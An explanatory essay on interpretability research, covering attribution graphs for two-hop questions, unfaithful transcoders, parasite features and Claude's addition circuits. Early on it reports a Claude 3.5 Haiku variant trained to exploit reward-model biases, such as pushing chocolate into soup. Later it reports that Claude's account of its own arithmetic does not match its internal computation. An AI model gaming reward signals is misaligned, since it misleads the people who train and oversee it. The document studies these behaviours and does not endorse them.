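"Sacramento" has the higher logit whenever *d* is less than 4*s*, or when the direct path supplies less than 80% of the original logit. For instance, if the direct path supplied 3.5 and the stepwise path 1.5, the swap would put "Austin" at 0.5 and "Sacramento" at 3, and the model would answer "Sacramento" with a probability of 92%. A researcher could therefore get an impressive result from a model that relied mostly on the direct path. Switching Texas off and adding California at normal strength would be a stricter test, because the answer would change only if the direct path supplied less than half of the original logit.

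Lindsey and colleagues found a real case of a weak path that can decide the answer. They studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had undergone extra training to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One of these biases was to favor recipes that included chocolate, even where it was unsuitable. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the attribution graph, the features representing reward-model biases raised "chocolate" only weakly, while other features, such as those for herbs and aromatics, raised it more. Yet steering the bias features negatively was enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

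A researcher could isolate the direct path on the Dallas prompt by switching off the Dallas features while holding the Texas features at their normal values. Any fall in the "Austin" logit would then come from routes that skip Texas. Lindsey and colleagues don't report this experiment. Their evidence for the direct path is the edge in the graph, which could partly be a product of the measuring tool, whereas their evidence for the stepwise path includes changes in the real model's answers.

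### Two routes to "basketball"

Paths that start at different words are easier to separate. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it predicted "basketball" with 65% probability. One path starts at "plays" and "sport" and activates "say a sport" features, which raise "basketball", "football" and other sports. The other starts at "Michael Jordan" and activates basketball-related features, which raise "basketball" and lower "football".

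When the researchers inhibited either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group, the "basketball" logit changed a lot but the other group changed comparatively little. The two routes to "basketball" are therefore largely separate, and both affect its logit. The Dallas prompt doesn't allow this test because inhibiting Dallas also shuts down Texas.

The Jordan route also has a shorter version, because the "Michael Jordan" features connect directly to the "basketball" logit. So even this one-hop question contains a small feedforward loop, in which the Jordan features activate basketball features and both raise that logit.

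Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku give some idea of what the general path does when a question names a person unfamiliar to the model. Lindsey and colleagues asked it which sport one such person, Michael Batkin, plays. Features related to sports pushed it towards naming a sport, but "can't answer" features outweighed them, and the model responded with an apology. The "can't answer" features are active by default, but on the Michael Jordan question, features for familiar people and known answers suppress them.

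The researchers then activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question. The model stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Apparently, the general path is enough to produce some sport, but the model needs information about the person to choose the right one. The Jordan paths therefore complement each other more than the Dallas paths do, though the experiment doesn't show whether the path specific to Jordan could produce "basketball" alone.

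The answer also depends on the known-answer features, which an account of only two paths would leave out. These features don't favour any particular sport, but when the researchers inhibited them on the Jordan question, the model sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

### The same question in other models

The original Dallas result comes from one prompt in one closed model. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations reported replicating it in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. On the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model first activated Texas features and then "say Austin" features. The graph also contained shortcut paths straight from Dallas to Austin.

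This is the closest match to the original finding because it includes both paths. It also shows that the pattern isn't limited to Anthropic's models or to one wording of the question. But it is again a single graph about Dallas. The group describes such graphs as "execution traces", meaning that they record what happened on one input and don't directly reveal a general procedure. In many other cases, the group couldn't trace important circuits because error nodes were too prevalent.

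Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the model's own neurons instead of using a trained replacement for the MLPs. This avoids the replacement's errors, although their method still freezes attention patterns. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and wrote 50 questions about state capitals. On the Dallas question, their method found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. They picked out 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups as in the Claude study.

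The match is weaker evidence than the steering results, because the researchers knew which groups the earlier study had found and selected the neurons by hand. In the steering experiments, scaling any group except "state" by a suitable factor changed Llama's top prediction, and "state" was also the group that mattered least in Claude. When the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, Llama still named state capitals, but those of other states.

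They also tested the most influential "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions, multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2. For most questions, changing this one neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This intervention was much gentler than the ones on Claude because none of the multipliers was negative. The result is evidence that Llama has the state available and uses a separate step to turn it into a capital. On the questions where the answer switched, any direct path either depends on the same neuron or is too weak to keep the capital on top without it.

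The neurons' descriptions show that direct and stepwise paths are harder to tell apart than the diagrams suggest. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds primarily to Houston, and the other responds to various places in Texas, so it already carries some information about the state. If this second neuron promotes "Austin" without going through the "Texas" group, a researcher who follows the labels would count this as a direct path, but someone else could reasonably argue that the model has already computed the bridge. The main text of the study gives no share for a direct path, and any such share would depend on whether the researcher counted cases like this one as direct.

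*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* provides a different kind of evidence because it uses patching rather than attribution graphs. Replacing one country with another in a pair of Gemma-2-27B's attention heads worked well when the prompt contained 20 example pairs, but much less well with fewer. With only two example pairs, the new country's capital still ranked around 1,000th or lower in about 30% of cases.

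With very few examples, the heads' activity already distinguished between countries to some degree, but patching it had little effect, so the bridge was present before it had much influence on the answer. The model in this study has to infer the relation between the paired words from the examples, whereas a Dallas prompt specifies a capital outright. The study found other heads, mostly in deeper layers, that respond to the type of answer needed, such as a capital or a calling code. They seem to play a similar role to the "say a capital" features in Claude.

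The smaller Gemma-2-2B had a weaker, noisier version of the same mechanism and much lower accuracy. The study also found the mechanism in puzzles that link products, founders and headquarters through an unnamed company. This matters because most of the other evidence is about capitals, which may not be typical because they appear very often in training data and have few possible answers.

### How often do both paths occur?

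Lindsey and colleagues call parallel mechanisms the rule because they found several pathways for almost every prompt they investigated. Their claim is broader than saying that direct and stepwise paths usually coexist. It includes complementary pathways, such as the two routes to "basketball", and competing ones, as when one part of the model promotes complying with a harmful request and another promotes refusing.

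The claim also covers only a selected set of prompts. The researchers describe their published cases as existence proofs and as a biased sample, drawn from the quarter or so of prompts on which their method worked well. The bias could go either way, since the unreadable graphs might contain even more parallel paths or a single mechanism that the tool can't represent. In a graph with thousands of edges, it would be surprising to find only one route from the question to the answer. It would be more useful to know how often a second route influences the answer enough to matter, which can't be determined by counting pathways.

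There is some evidence of similar patterns outside geography. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and several other symptoms, and asked which further symptom to check for. Claude answered "visual disturbances". Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never named the condition. When the researchers inhibited these features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of another possible diagnosis. Here the diagnosis serves as the bridge entity. Across similar medical prompts, the researchers saw logical steps of this kind alongside many parallel heuristics, some of which seemed more clinically sound than others.

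Studying a larger sample means labeling the features in every graph, which can take a researcher one to two hours per graph by hand. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, instead used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to read descriptions of the features and sort them into groups. This cost around five cents per graph on the simpler graphs. They applied the method to 1,000 graphs of Gemma-2-2B completing snippets from Wikipedia. A second model rated how interesting the graphs were, and the researchers reviewed the top ten and found two worth presenting.

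In one of the two, several candidate answers are active at once. The text ends partway through naming a film's award ("the Academy Award for Best"), and the graph has separate groups for animation, documentaries and other categories. These parallel paths lead to different answers, not to the same one. The figure of two out of 1,000 can't be used to estimate how common parallel paths are, because the filter selected for interesting cases.

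Their other test comes closer to giving a frequency. They wrote 100 two-hop questions about capitals, 50 with a US state as the bridge and 50 with a country. GPT-5 mini identified a group of features for the bridge in 97 of the 100 graphs. The researchers checked the other three and found bridge features in two that the labelling had missed, but none in the third. They had pruned the graphs to roughly the 40 to 80 most influential nodes, so the bridge features had more than a minor influence.

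GPT-5 mini had the question when it named the groups, which may have biased its labels toward the expected state or country. But interventions on the groups support the labels. Setting the bridge features to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly. Zero is a more natural setting than −2, so these results are also better evidence that the stepwise path contributes to ordinary answers.

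The patching study found only a weak bridge mechanism in the same model, probably because its prompts state neither relation, while Patel and colleagues' questions state both. Results also vary between kinds of question. The film directors, for example, were almost always missing from the middle layers of Llama 3 (3B), so the 97% figure shouldn't be applied to two-hop questions in general.

The main text of the study doesn't report how often the direct path occurs. The labelling method wouldn't show this without further work, because it sorts features by their descriptions and ignores how much they influence one another. It can detect that Texas is in the graph, but it doesn't check for an edge from Dallas to "say Austin" that bypasses Texas.

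## Is the direct path in the model or in the measuring tool?

Part of the direct path from Dallas to "Austin" may come from the tool that Lindsey and colleagues used to find it. Their graph relies on a cross-layer transcoder. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) shows that when A causes B and B causes C, such a transcoder can represent A as causing both B and C, with no link from B to C. On the Dallas prompt, part of the stepwise path through Texas would then look direct. Other methods can miss a bridge entity that the model uses.

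### A two-step network that looks like one step

The researchers set the weights of a tiny network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each of which is 1 or −1, and it has to decide whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Its neurons apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first layer computes:

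e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer computes:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. g and h work the same way for the other pair of inputs, so e + f + g + h is the number of pairs whose two inputs differ, and i is 1 only if the inputs differ in both pairs. The network has no direct path, because the inputs can affect i only through e, f, g and h.

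The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but under enough pressure to use few features, its second layer was never active and eight first-layer features produced the whole output. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote the correct values for both layers at once. The other four each detected that a pair did not differ and cancelled the matching intermediate values. The transcoder had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. A per-layer transcoder, whose features can write only to their own layer, was just as accurate and kept both steps.

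How a replacement works matters even if its outputs are always right, because the two versions respond differently to interventions. Erasing e, f, g and h before the second layer always leaves the real network with i = 0. In the transcoder's version, the first-layer features write i directly, so the same intervention would not change i.

The error comes from the way researchers train these transcoders. Training rewards accurate outputs and penalises active features, because graphs with fewer features are easier to read. It doesn't reward having the same intermediate steps as the model. In *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, the penalty for each feature is:

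penalty = tanh(k × activation × combined length of the vectors the feature writes)

Here k is a constant, and tanh is a function that levels off at 1. Suppose k and all the activations are 1. A faithful transcoder might use one feature to write a vector of length 1 for the intermediate result and another to write a vector of length 1 for the answer. Each feature adds a penalty of tanh(1) = 0.76, for a total of 1.52. If a single early feature writes both vectors, to different layers, their combined length is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 and the penalty is only tanh(1.41) = 0.89. Some transcoders instead allow a fixed number of active features, and a feature that writes both vectors still counts as one.

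The Claude graph has edges from Texas to "say Austin", so its transcoder can't have collapsed the whole chain, but it could have absorbed part of it. Suppose later MLPs at the word "Dallas" use information about Texas to add something that favours "Austin". An early Dallas feature could write the same thing to those layers by itself. Attention would then carry it to the end of the prompt, where it would look like direct influence from Dallas.

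### Signs of the same bias in real models

The toy result might not carry over to language models. A lookup table is easy to build for 16 inputs, but a language model receives far more, and replacing a deep calculation with a shallow one usually takes many more features. The researchers looked for signs of the same effect in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B.

In GPT-2 small, the first layer of their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers of active features in every layer. They also made attribution graphs for dozens of prompts in Gemma-2-2B. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contribution to the top answer came from features in the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders it built up steadily through the model.

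The two tools can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same prompt. Gemma-2-2B has memorized the MIT License, a standard software licence, and completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". With per-layer transcoders, the researchers found one group of features that promotes present-tense verbs and another that promotes all forms of "sell". The verb features were also active on 11 of 20 other prompts with lists of verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering the verb features negatively changed the model's answer to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features, and suggested that the model simply looks the word up.

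Nobody knows the true circuit in this case, so the per-layer version could be the wrong one. But the verb features affect the real model's answer as their label predicts, which is some evidence that the cross-layer transcoder missed a real step.

The bias seems milder in a newer model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with a budget of 360 active features per token that it could distribute freely over 36 layers. Most went to the middle layers, whose outputs are the hardest to reproduce. But the third layer, whose output is easy to reproduce, received 13.8 features, almost as many as the peak of 14.4. The last layer received only 0.9, partly because earlier features had already written much of its output. Zhuo and colleagues consider the early surplus consistent with the incentive to use early features to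 reproduce the outputs of later layers.

One proposed fix is to add up the lengths of the vectors a feature writes instead of combining the vectors. In the example above, the early feature's length would then be 2. But tanh(2) is 0.96, so its penalty would still be lower than that of two separate features. This may help explain why an informal trial of the fix on Qwen 3 made little difference to the number of active features in each layer. Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest jumps but not the shorter ones.

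### A transcoder can memorise what the model does not

Per-layer transcoders are a useful comparison, but they can be unfaithful too. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes an example from Anthropic in which a model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one. The model handles each number separately, computing ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder that learns to imitate this model normally finds the same solution.

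Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear repeatedly in the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this whole list and produced the whole answer. That let it handle the list with one active feature instead of three, although the model itself processed the list like any other. Such features appear when the data contains repetition and training penalises active features, and they become more likely as the repetition or the penalty increases.

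Text about Texas often mentions Dallas and Austin together, so a transcoder might learn a link between them that the model doesn't use. Suppose one layer infers Texas from Dallas and a later layer infers Austin from Texas. The residual stream still contains information about Dallas at the later layer, so a transcoder for that layer could learn to predict "Austin" from Dallas. The graph would then have a direct edge from Dallas to Austin even though the real layer responds only to Texas.

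The difference shows up when one input changes and the others stay fixed. On Olah's repeated list, a small change in the second number doesn't affect the model's first output, but it does affect the transcoder's, because the memorised feature responds to the first three numbers together. The Jacobian is the table of how sensitive each output is to each input. In this example, the memorised feature disappeared when the transcoder was penalised for differences between its Jacobian and that of the model. Olah doubts that an exact match would be desirable in a real model, where one neuron can help represent several unrelated features.

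Existing transcoders are far from an exact match for the MLPs they approximate. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured how closely the Jacobians of per-layer transcoders agree with those of the real MLPs in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the transcoder for one layer scored about 0.3. Features that closely matched a single neuron accounted for almost all of that score, and the others scored only about 0.05 on their own. When the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared also matched single neurons.

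Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined two open cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it tended to resemble any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that a direct edge is more trustworthy if both of its features match neurons and neither relies on writing to much later layers.

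### A bridge that the logit lens cannot read

Decoding methods can err in the other direction. The logit lens looks for Texas along one direction, the model's stored vector for the word "Texas". But suppose that a model represents the state with two numbers, x and y, that have the same sign for Texas and opposite signs for California:

| State | Possible values of (x, y) | Average | ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(−x − y) |
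| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| California | (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

No single direction separates the two states, so the logit lens would detect neither. A later MLP could still distinguish them perfectly with two neurons, as the last column shows. The model would then have a working stepwise path, even though the bridge would appear to be missing.

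This example is artificial, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies suggesting that networks encode some information non-linearly. A researcher can also miss a bridge by looking in the wrong place, such as at the final word when the model stores Texas at "Dallas".

Khandelwal and Pavlick's failure to find film directors represented in Llama 3 (3B) is therefore only weak evidence that the model goes straight from a film to its director's birth year. The evidence would be stronger if changing the film still changed the answer while the model's representation of the director was held fixed. That is difficult to test if nobody can find where the model represents the director.

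### A choice made by attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to explain why attention heads look where they do, which the original graphs leave out because they freeze attention patterns. An attention head scores each earlier position by comparing it with the current one. If both positions are sums of features, the score is a sum too:

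score = sum, over every pair of features, of (feature at the current position) × W × (feature at the earlier position)

W is a table of weights specific to the head. Multiplying this out gives one number for every pair, so a researcher can see which pairs made the head attend to a word. The method also records how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the answer depended on fairly similar features at "banana", but different attention heads carried their influence. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another does when it doesn't. Steering the inputs to attention from yellow towards red moved attention from one set to the other and changed "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence of the two steps they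 had expected, which were working out that bananas are yellow and then comparing this with the colour in the question.

The same heads helped Claude check whether 18 + 5 = 23. Features for numbers separated by 5 interacted with the features for "5", and the researchers again saw no clear sign that Claude first computed the sum and then compared it with 23. So a task that appears to take two steps can depend on a match that attention makes directly, which a graph with frozen attention would leave out.

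Attention could also make the two paths to "Austin" depend on each other. Suppose that a head gives "Dallas" a score of 3, of which 2 comes from Texas features there and 1 from Dallas features, and that the only other word available to it scores 0. The head then gives 95% of its attention to "Dallas". Without the Texas features, the score drops to 1 and the attention to 73%. An apparently direct edge of strength 2 through this head would then fall to about 1.5, so about a quarter of the "direct" contribution depends on the Texas step.

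Kamath and colleagues did not include a two-hop factual question in their case studies. Their method uses features of the residual stream at every layer so that each edge crosses only one attention layer, but this makes the influences that pass through MLPs non-linear again. And because a head divides a fixed amount of attention among positions, explaining the score of one word doesn't fully explain why the head attended to it more than to the others.

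### Different neurons can change the same answer

Even an error-free tool might not find a single set of components that counts as "the" path. In a 2026 demonstration, the interpretability company Goodfire gave Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King*, and the model answered "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model instead answered "Simba", the bridge entity. The probability of "Scar" was then 24%, compared with 91% when Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

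*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested how much of such a group is necessary. It used two-hop questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The matching one-hop question was "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer, Simba, is the bridge. The study selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them on each two-hop question that a model could answer. For each subset, it copied the neurons' activity from the one-hop question into the model's run on the two-hop question. An answer counted as flipped if the model then gave the bridge a higher logit than the correct answer.

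| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flipped the Lion King answer | Flipped questions with non-overlapping sufficient subsets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

When the models wrote out their answers, they began with the bridge on 9, 9 and 8 questions. Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer.

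In 17 of the 28 flipped cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. Such subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had originally preferred the right answer by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where the margin was larger. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cutoff after seeing some of the data.

Non-overlapping subsets of neurons could each flip the answer simply because their effects add up. Suppose there are four neurons, and patching each one shifts the margin by 2.5. If the original margin is 4, any two neurons can flip the answer, so the four can be split into two pairs that each work. If the margin is 6, flipping the answer takes three neurons, and any two groups of three must overlap. Whether the neurons appear interchangeable therefore depends on the margin, even though their individual effects are the same. The measured effects were close to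 additive, so non-overlapping subsets don't have to be separate mechanisms.

The study is small, with 20 hand-written questions, of which at most 11 qualified for each model, and it intervenes only at the last word. Yavuz confirmed the non-overlapping subsets by comparing logits, not by having the models write answers. The patches also come from a question that the model answers with "Simba", so they may push it to say "Simba" whether or not it uses Simba as a bridge in the longer question. Copying activity from an unrelated two-hop question also removed most of the margin, which suggests that general disruption accounts for part of the effect.

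Other work has also found that circuits aren't unique. Yavuz cites Méloux and colleagues, who found several valid explanations for the same behaviour in small networks, and Chen and colleagues, who found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models. Researchers who say that "the direct path" produces an answer should therefore specify which components they mean and whether other components could produce the same answer. Measuring the total effect that bypasses the bridge is safer than treating one group of neurons as the whole path.

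### Interventions can create the link they test for

Intervening on the real model avoids the errors of a replacement model, but a successful intervention can still mislead. Sutter and colleagues show this with a method that searches the model's activity for a direction that behaves like a hypothesised intermediate result. If swapping the activity along that direction between prompts changes the answers as predicted, the model seems to compute that result.

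A model could store the gender of a sentence's subject in one number and use a second number to choose between "is" and "are". Only the second number affects the verb: a negative value gives "is" and a positive one gives "are". For "the man" the numbers are (−1, −0.5), and for "the woman" they are (1, −0.5), so both get "is". If a researcher replaces the man's value along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the woman's, this adds (1, 1) to the man's numbers. They become (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". The swap makes gender seem to control the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it.

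Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They proved that a suitable search can always find such a feature if one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output, even if the two directions are unrelated. They then found the false link between gender and verbs in Pythia-1B.

The researchers found a more plausible-looking case in Llama 3.1 8B. When adding 27 and 64, people carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens. The researchers found a direction in the model that seemed to represent this carry. If so, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps were highly effective. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions involved, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% normally. The dimensions seemed hardly necessary, although other components might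 have compensated for their removal, and Llama could still compute a carry in some other form.

A search for the bridge on two-hop questions could go wrong in the same way. One direction might separate cities in Texas from cities in California, and another might steer the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", without the model using the first to set the second. The Texas swaps in Claude are less vulnerable because Lindsey and colleagues chose the features before the experiments instead of searching for a direction that would change the answer. But Sutter and colleagues suspect that a sparse dictionary could also merge two unrelated directions into one feature, so the swaps could still have this problem.

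### Checks for a direct path

Cross-layer transcoders have a known bias towards direct edges. The case for the direct path rests mainly on such edges, so the bias weakens it more than the case for the stepwise path, which interventions also support.

A simple first check is whether the edge from Dallas to "Austin" appears with different tools. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the circuit-tracer library supports both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders. The neuron-based method of Arora and colleagues doesn't use transcoders, so its graphs can't contain shortcuts introduced by one. If the edge appears with all three methods, researchers should check that its "Dallas" end doesn't already represent Texas, as one of the neurons in Llama seemed to. Attention attributions could show whether the heads that carry the edge attend to "Dallas" because of Texas.

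The more decisive test is to replace the Dallas features in the real model with those from the Oakland prompt, while holding the Texas features fixed and letting attention respond. If there is a direct path, "Austin" should become less likely and "Sacramento" more likely. To check that the model still represents the state as Texas, a researcher could make the same replacement and have the model name the city's state.

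The choice of control matters. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero and reduced the margin on questions about capitals by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the same neurons their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly the same on every question. The neurons mattered, but they showed no sign of carrying information about any particular capital. The equivalent control for the Dallas test is to use several other cities. Features from Oakland should favour "Sacramento" and features from Savannah should favour "Atlanta". If both only weaken "Austin", the replacement has probably damaged the computation without revealing a direct path.

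## How do parallel paths produce a sum?

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 through complementary paths, one for the size of the sum and one for its last digit. The two paths from Dallas to "Austin", by contrast, are redundant.

### An estimate and a last digit

Ameisen and colleagues made an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To find out what the features respond to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which ones activated each feature at the equals sign.

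The graph has three main kinds of features. "Add" features respond to one of the two numbers, lookup features respond to a combination of the two, and sum features respond to a property of the result. The magnitude path starts with add features for approximate numbers, such as "add something near 57". These activate a lookup feature for a number near 36 plus a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The last-digit path starts with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9. These activate a lookup feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. A third path of moderate precision also helps estimate the sum. Together the paths activate features for sums ending in 95, and the model answers "95".

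A rough estimate and a last digit are enough to determine the sum because any ten consecutive numbers include each last digit exactly once. If the estimate limits the sum to the numbers from 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum is 95.

The paths don't have to rule out any numbers completely, because they add to the same logits. Suppose the magnitude path gives each number a score of 9 minus its distance from 92, and the last-digit path gives 4 to every number ending in 5:

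| Candidate | From the magnitude path | From the last-digit path | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 92 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 94 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 95 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 96 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The model would answer 92 if it had only the magnitude path, and the last-digit path alone would not distinguish 95 from 15 or 45.

In this example, the last-digit path supplies 40% of the score for 95, and removing it changes the answer. The direct path supplied the same share in the simplified Dallas example, but the answer was still "Austin" without it. So a path's share of a logit doesn't by itself show whether the answer depends on that path. That also depends on how the path affects the scores of rival answers, and whether the remaining paths still give the candidate answers different scores.

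Both addition paths go through intermediate steps, unlike the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Neither path produces the whole answer on its own.

### Errors of exactly ten

If the band is wider than ten numbers, some last digits fit two of them. In a band of 15, from 85 to 99, five of the ten last digits fit two numbers, and in a band of 20 all ten do. The model could then get the last digit right and still give an answer that is 10 too high or too low. The same happens if the band is narrow enough but in the wrong place. With the scores in the table, the estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum. If it were 89 instead of 92, 85 would score higher than 95.

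An older open model called GPT-J often makes errors of this kind. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave it all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it got 19.5% of them wrong. Of the wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high.

Forgetting to carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were not significantly more common among the answers that were 10 too low. They trace the errors to the last stage of the computation, where GPT-J turns its internal representation of the sum into logits, the scores it gives to possible answers. These scores rise and fall with a period of 10, so when the answer is 95, 85 and 105 also score high. Smaller numbers also tend to score higher, which would explain why the wrong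 answers are more often too low than too high. This fits the idea of an exact last digit and an imprecise estimate, although it doesn't show that GPT-J has the same paths as Claude.

### Suppressing one path at a time

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by multiplying groups of features by −1 in the real model. When they did this to the features for numbers ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, the magnitude path stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98.

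Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits of these answers, because doubling the remaining digit explains only one of them. It fits 98, since 9 + 9 = 18. But suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should then give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, and the model answered 91. Both answers keep the 9 in the tens place, as they should if the magnitude path still works.

A simple estimate of 92 doesn't fully explain the answer of 98 either, because 88 also ends in 8 and is closer to 92. Other parts of the model probably helped keep the answer in the nineties, such as the features for numbers that start with 9 and the path of moderate precision.

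Suppressing the features for approximate numbers weakened the magnitude path but did not affect the last-digit path. When the researchers suppressed the lookup features for 6 + 9, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers. This suggests that the other paths can narrow the sum to a smaller range than the ten numbers the model needs, which gives it some margin for error.

Replacing a lookup feature is a cleaner test than suppressing one, because the replacement should change the answer to a specific digit. Lindsey and colleagues found that the same 6 + 9 feature was active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as the lookup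 account predicts, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

### Why one step is not enough

Ameisen and colleagues show that a single feature can't detect "the sum ends in 5" directly from the two numbers in one step if it adds up a contribution from each number and becomes active when the total passes a threshold. This helps explain why there are separate features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and every other pair of digits, which may seem wasteful.

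Take a simpler feature that should be active only when two numbers add up to 5. Let u(a) be the first number's contribution and v(b) the second's, with the threshold set at zero. The feature has to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so:

u(1) + v(4) > 0

u(2) + v(3) > 0

Adding these and regrouping the terms gives:

[u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 0

At least one of the two brackets must be positive, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which is 5.

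Lookup features solve this problem by each handling one combination of digits. If a 6 in the first number and a 9 in the second each contribute 1, a feature with a threshold of 1.5 is active only when both are present. A later feature for sums ending in 5 can add up the outputs of all the lookup features whose digits produce that ending.

The argument depends on how the neurons work. In Llama models, each MLP neuron roughly multiplies two such totals. For whole numbers a and b, the product (a + b − 4.5) × (5.5 − a − b) is positive only when a + b is 5, so this kind of neuron can detect a sum of 5 in one step. A transcoder feature can't, because it has only one total and one threshold. A transcoder trained on such a model might therefore need lookup features for a step that the model performs with one neuron.

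### Claude's explanation of its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to answer 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it had got the answer. Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph for the one-word answer contained the same add, lookup and sum features as before. Only the 6 + 9 step resembles the school method, because the magnitude path estimates the whole sum at once instead of adding the tens and a carried 1.

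Lindsey and colleagues think the model's explanation of addition doesn't match its circuits because it learns to explain and to add separately. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas the circuits that add numbers develop because they help it predict the right answer. Training doesn't require the explanation to describe the circuits. Anthropic compares the model's limited ability to describe its own workings to people's ignorance of how their brains work.

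### Heuristics, clocks and digit circuits

Other researchers have described addition in open models quite differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that models neither learn a general method for arithmetic nor memorise individual answers. They studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and used activation patching to rank neurons by their effect on the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer, were enough to get arithmetic right.

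The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for example, is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", it therefore promotes 158 but also nearby numbers. Other neurons respond to remainders, such as whether a number is even. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection a bag of heuristics.

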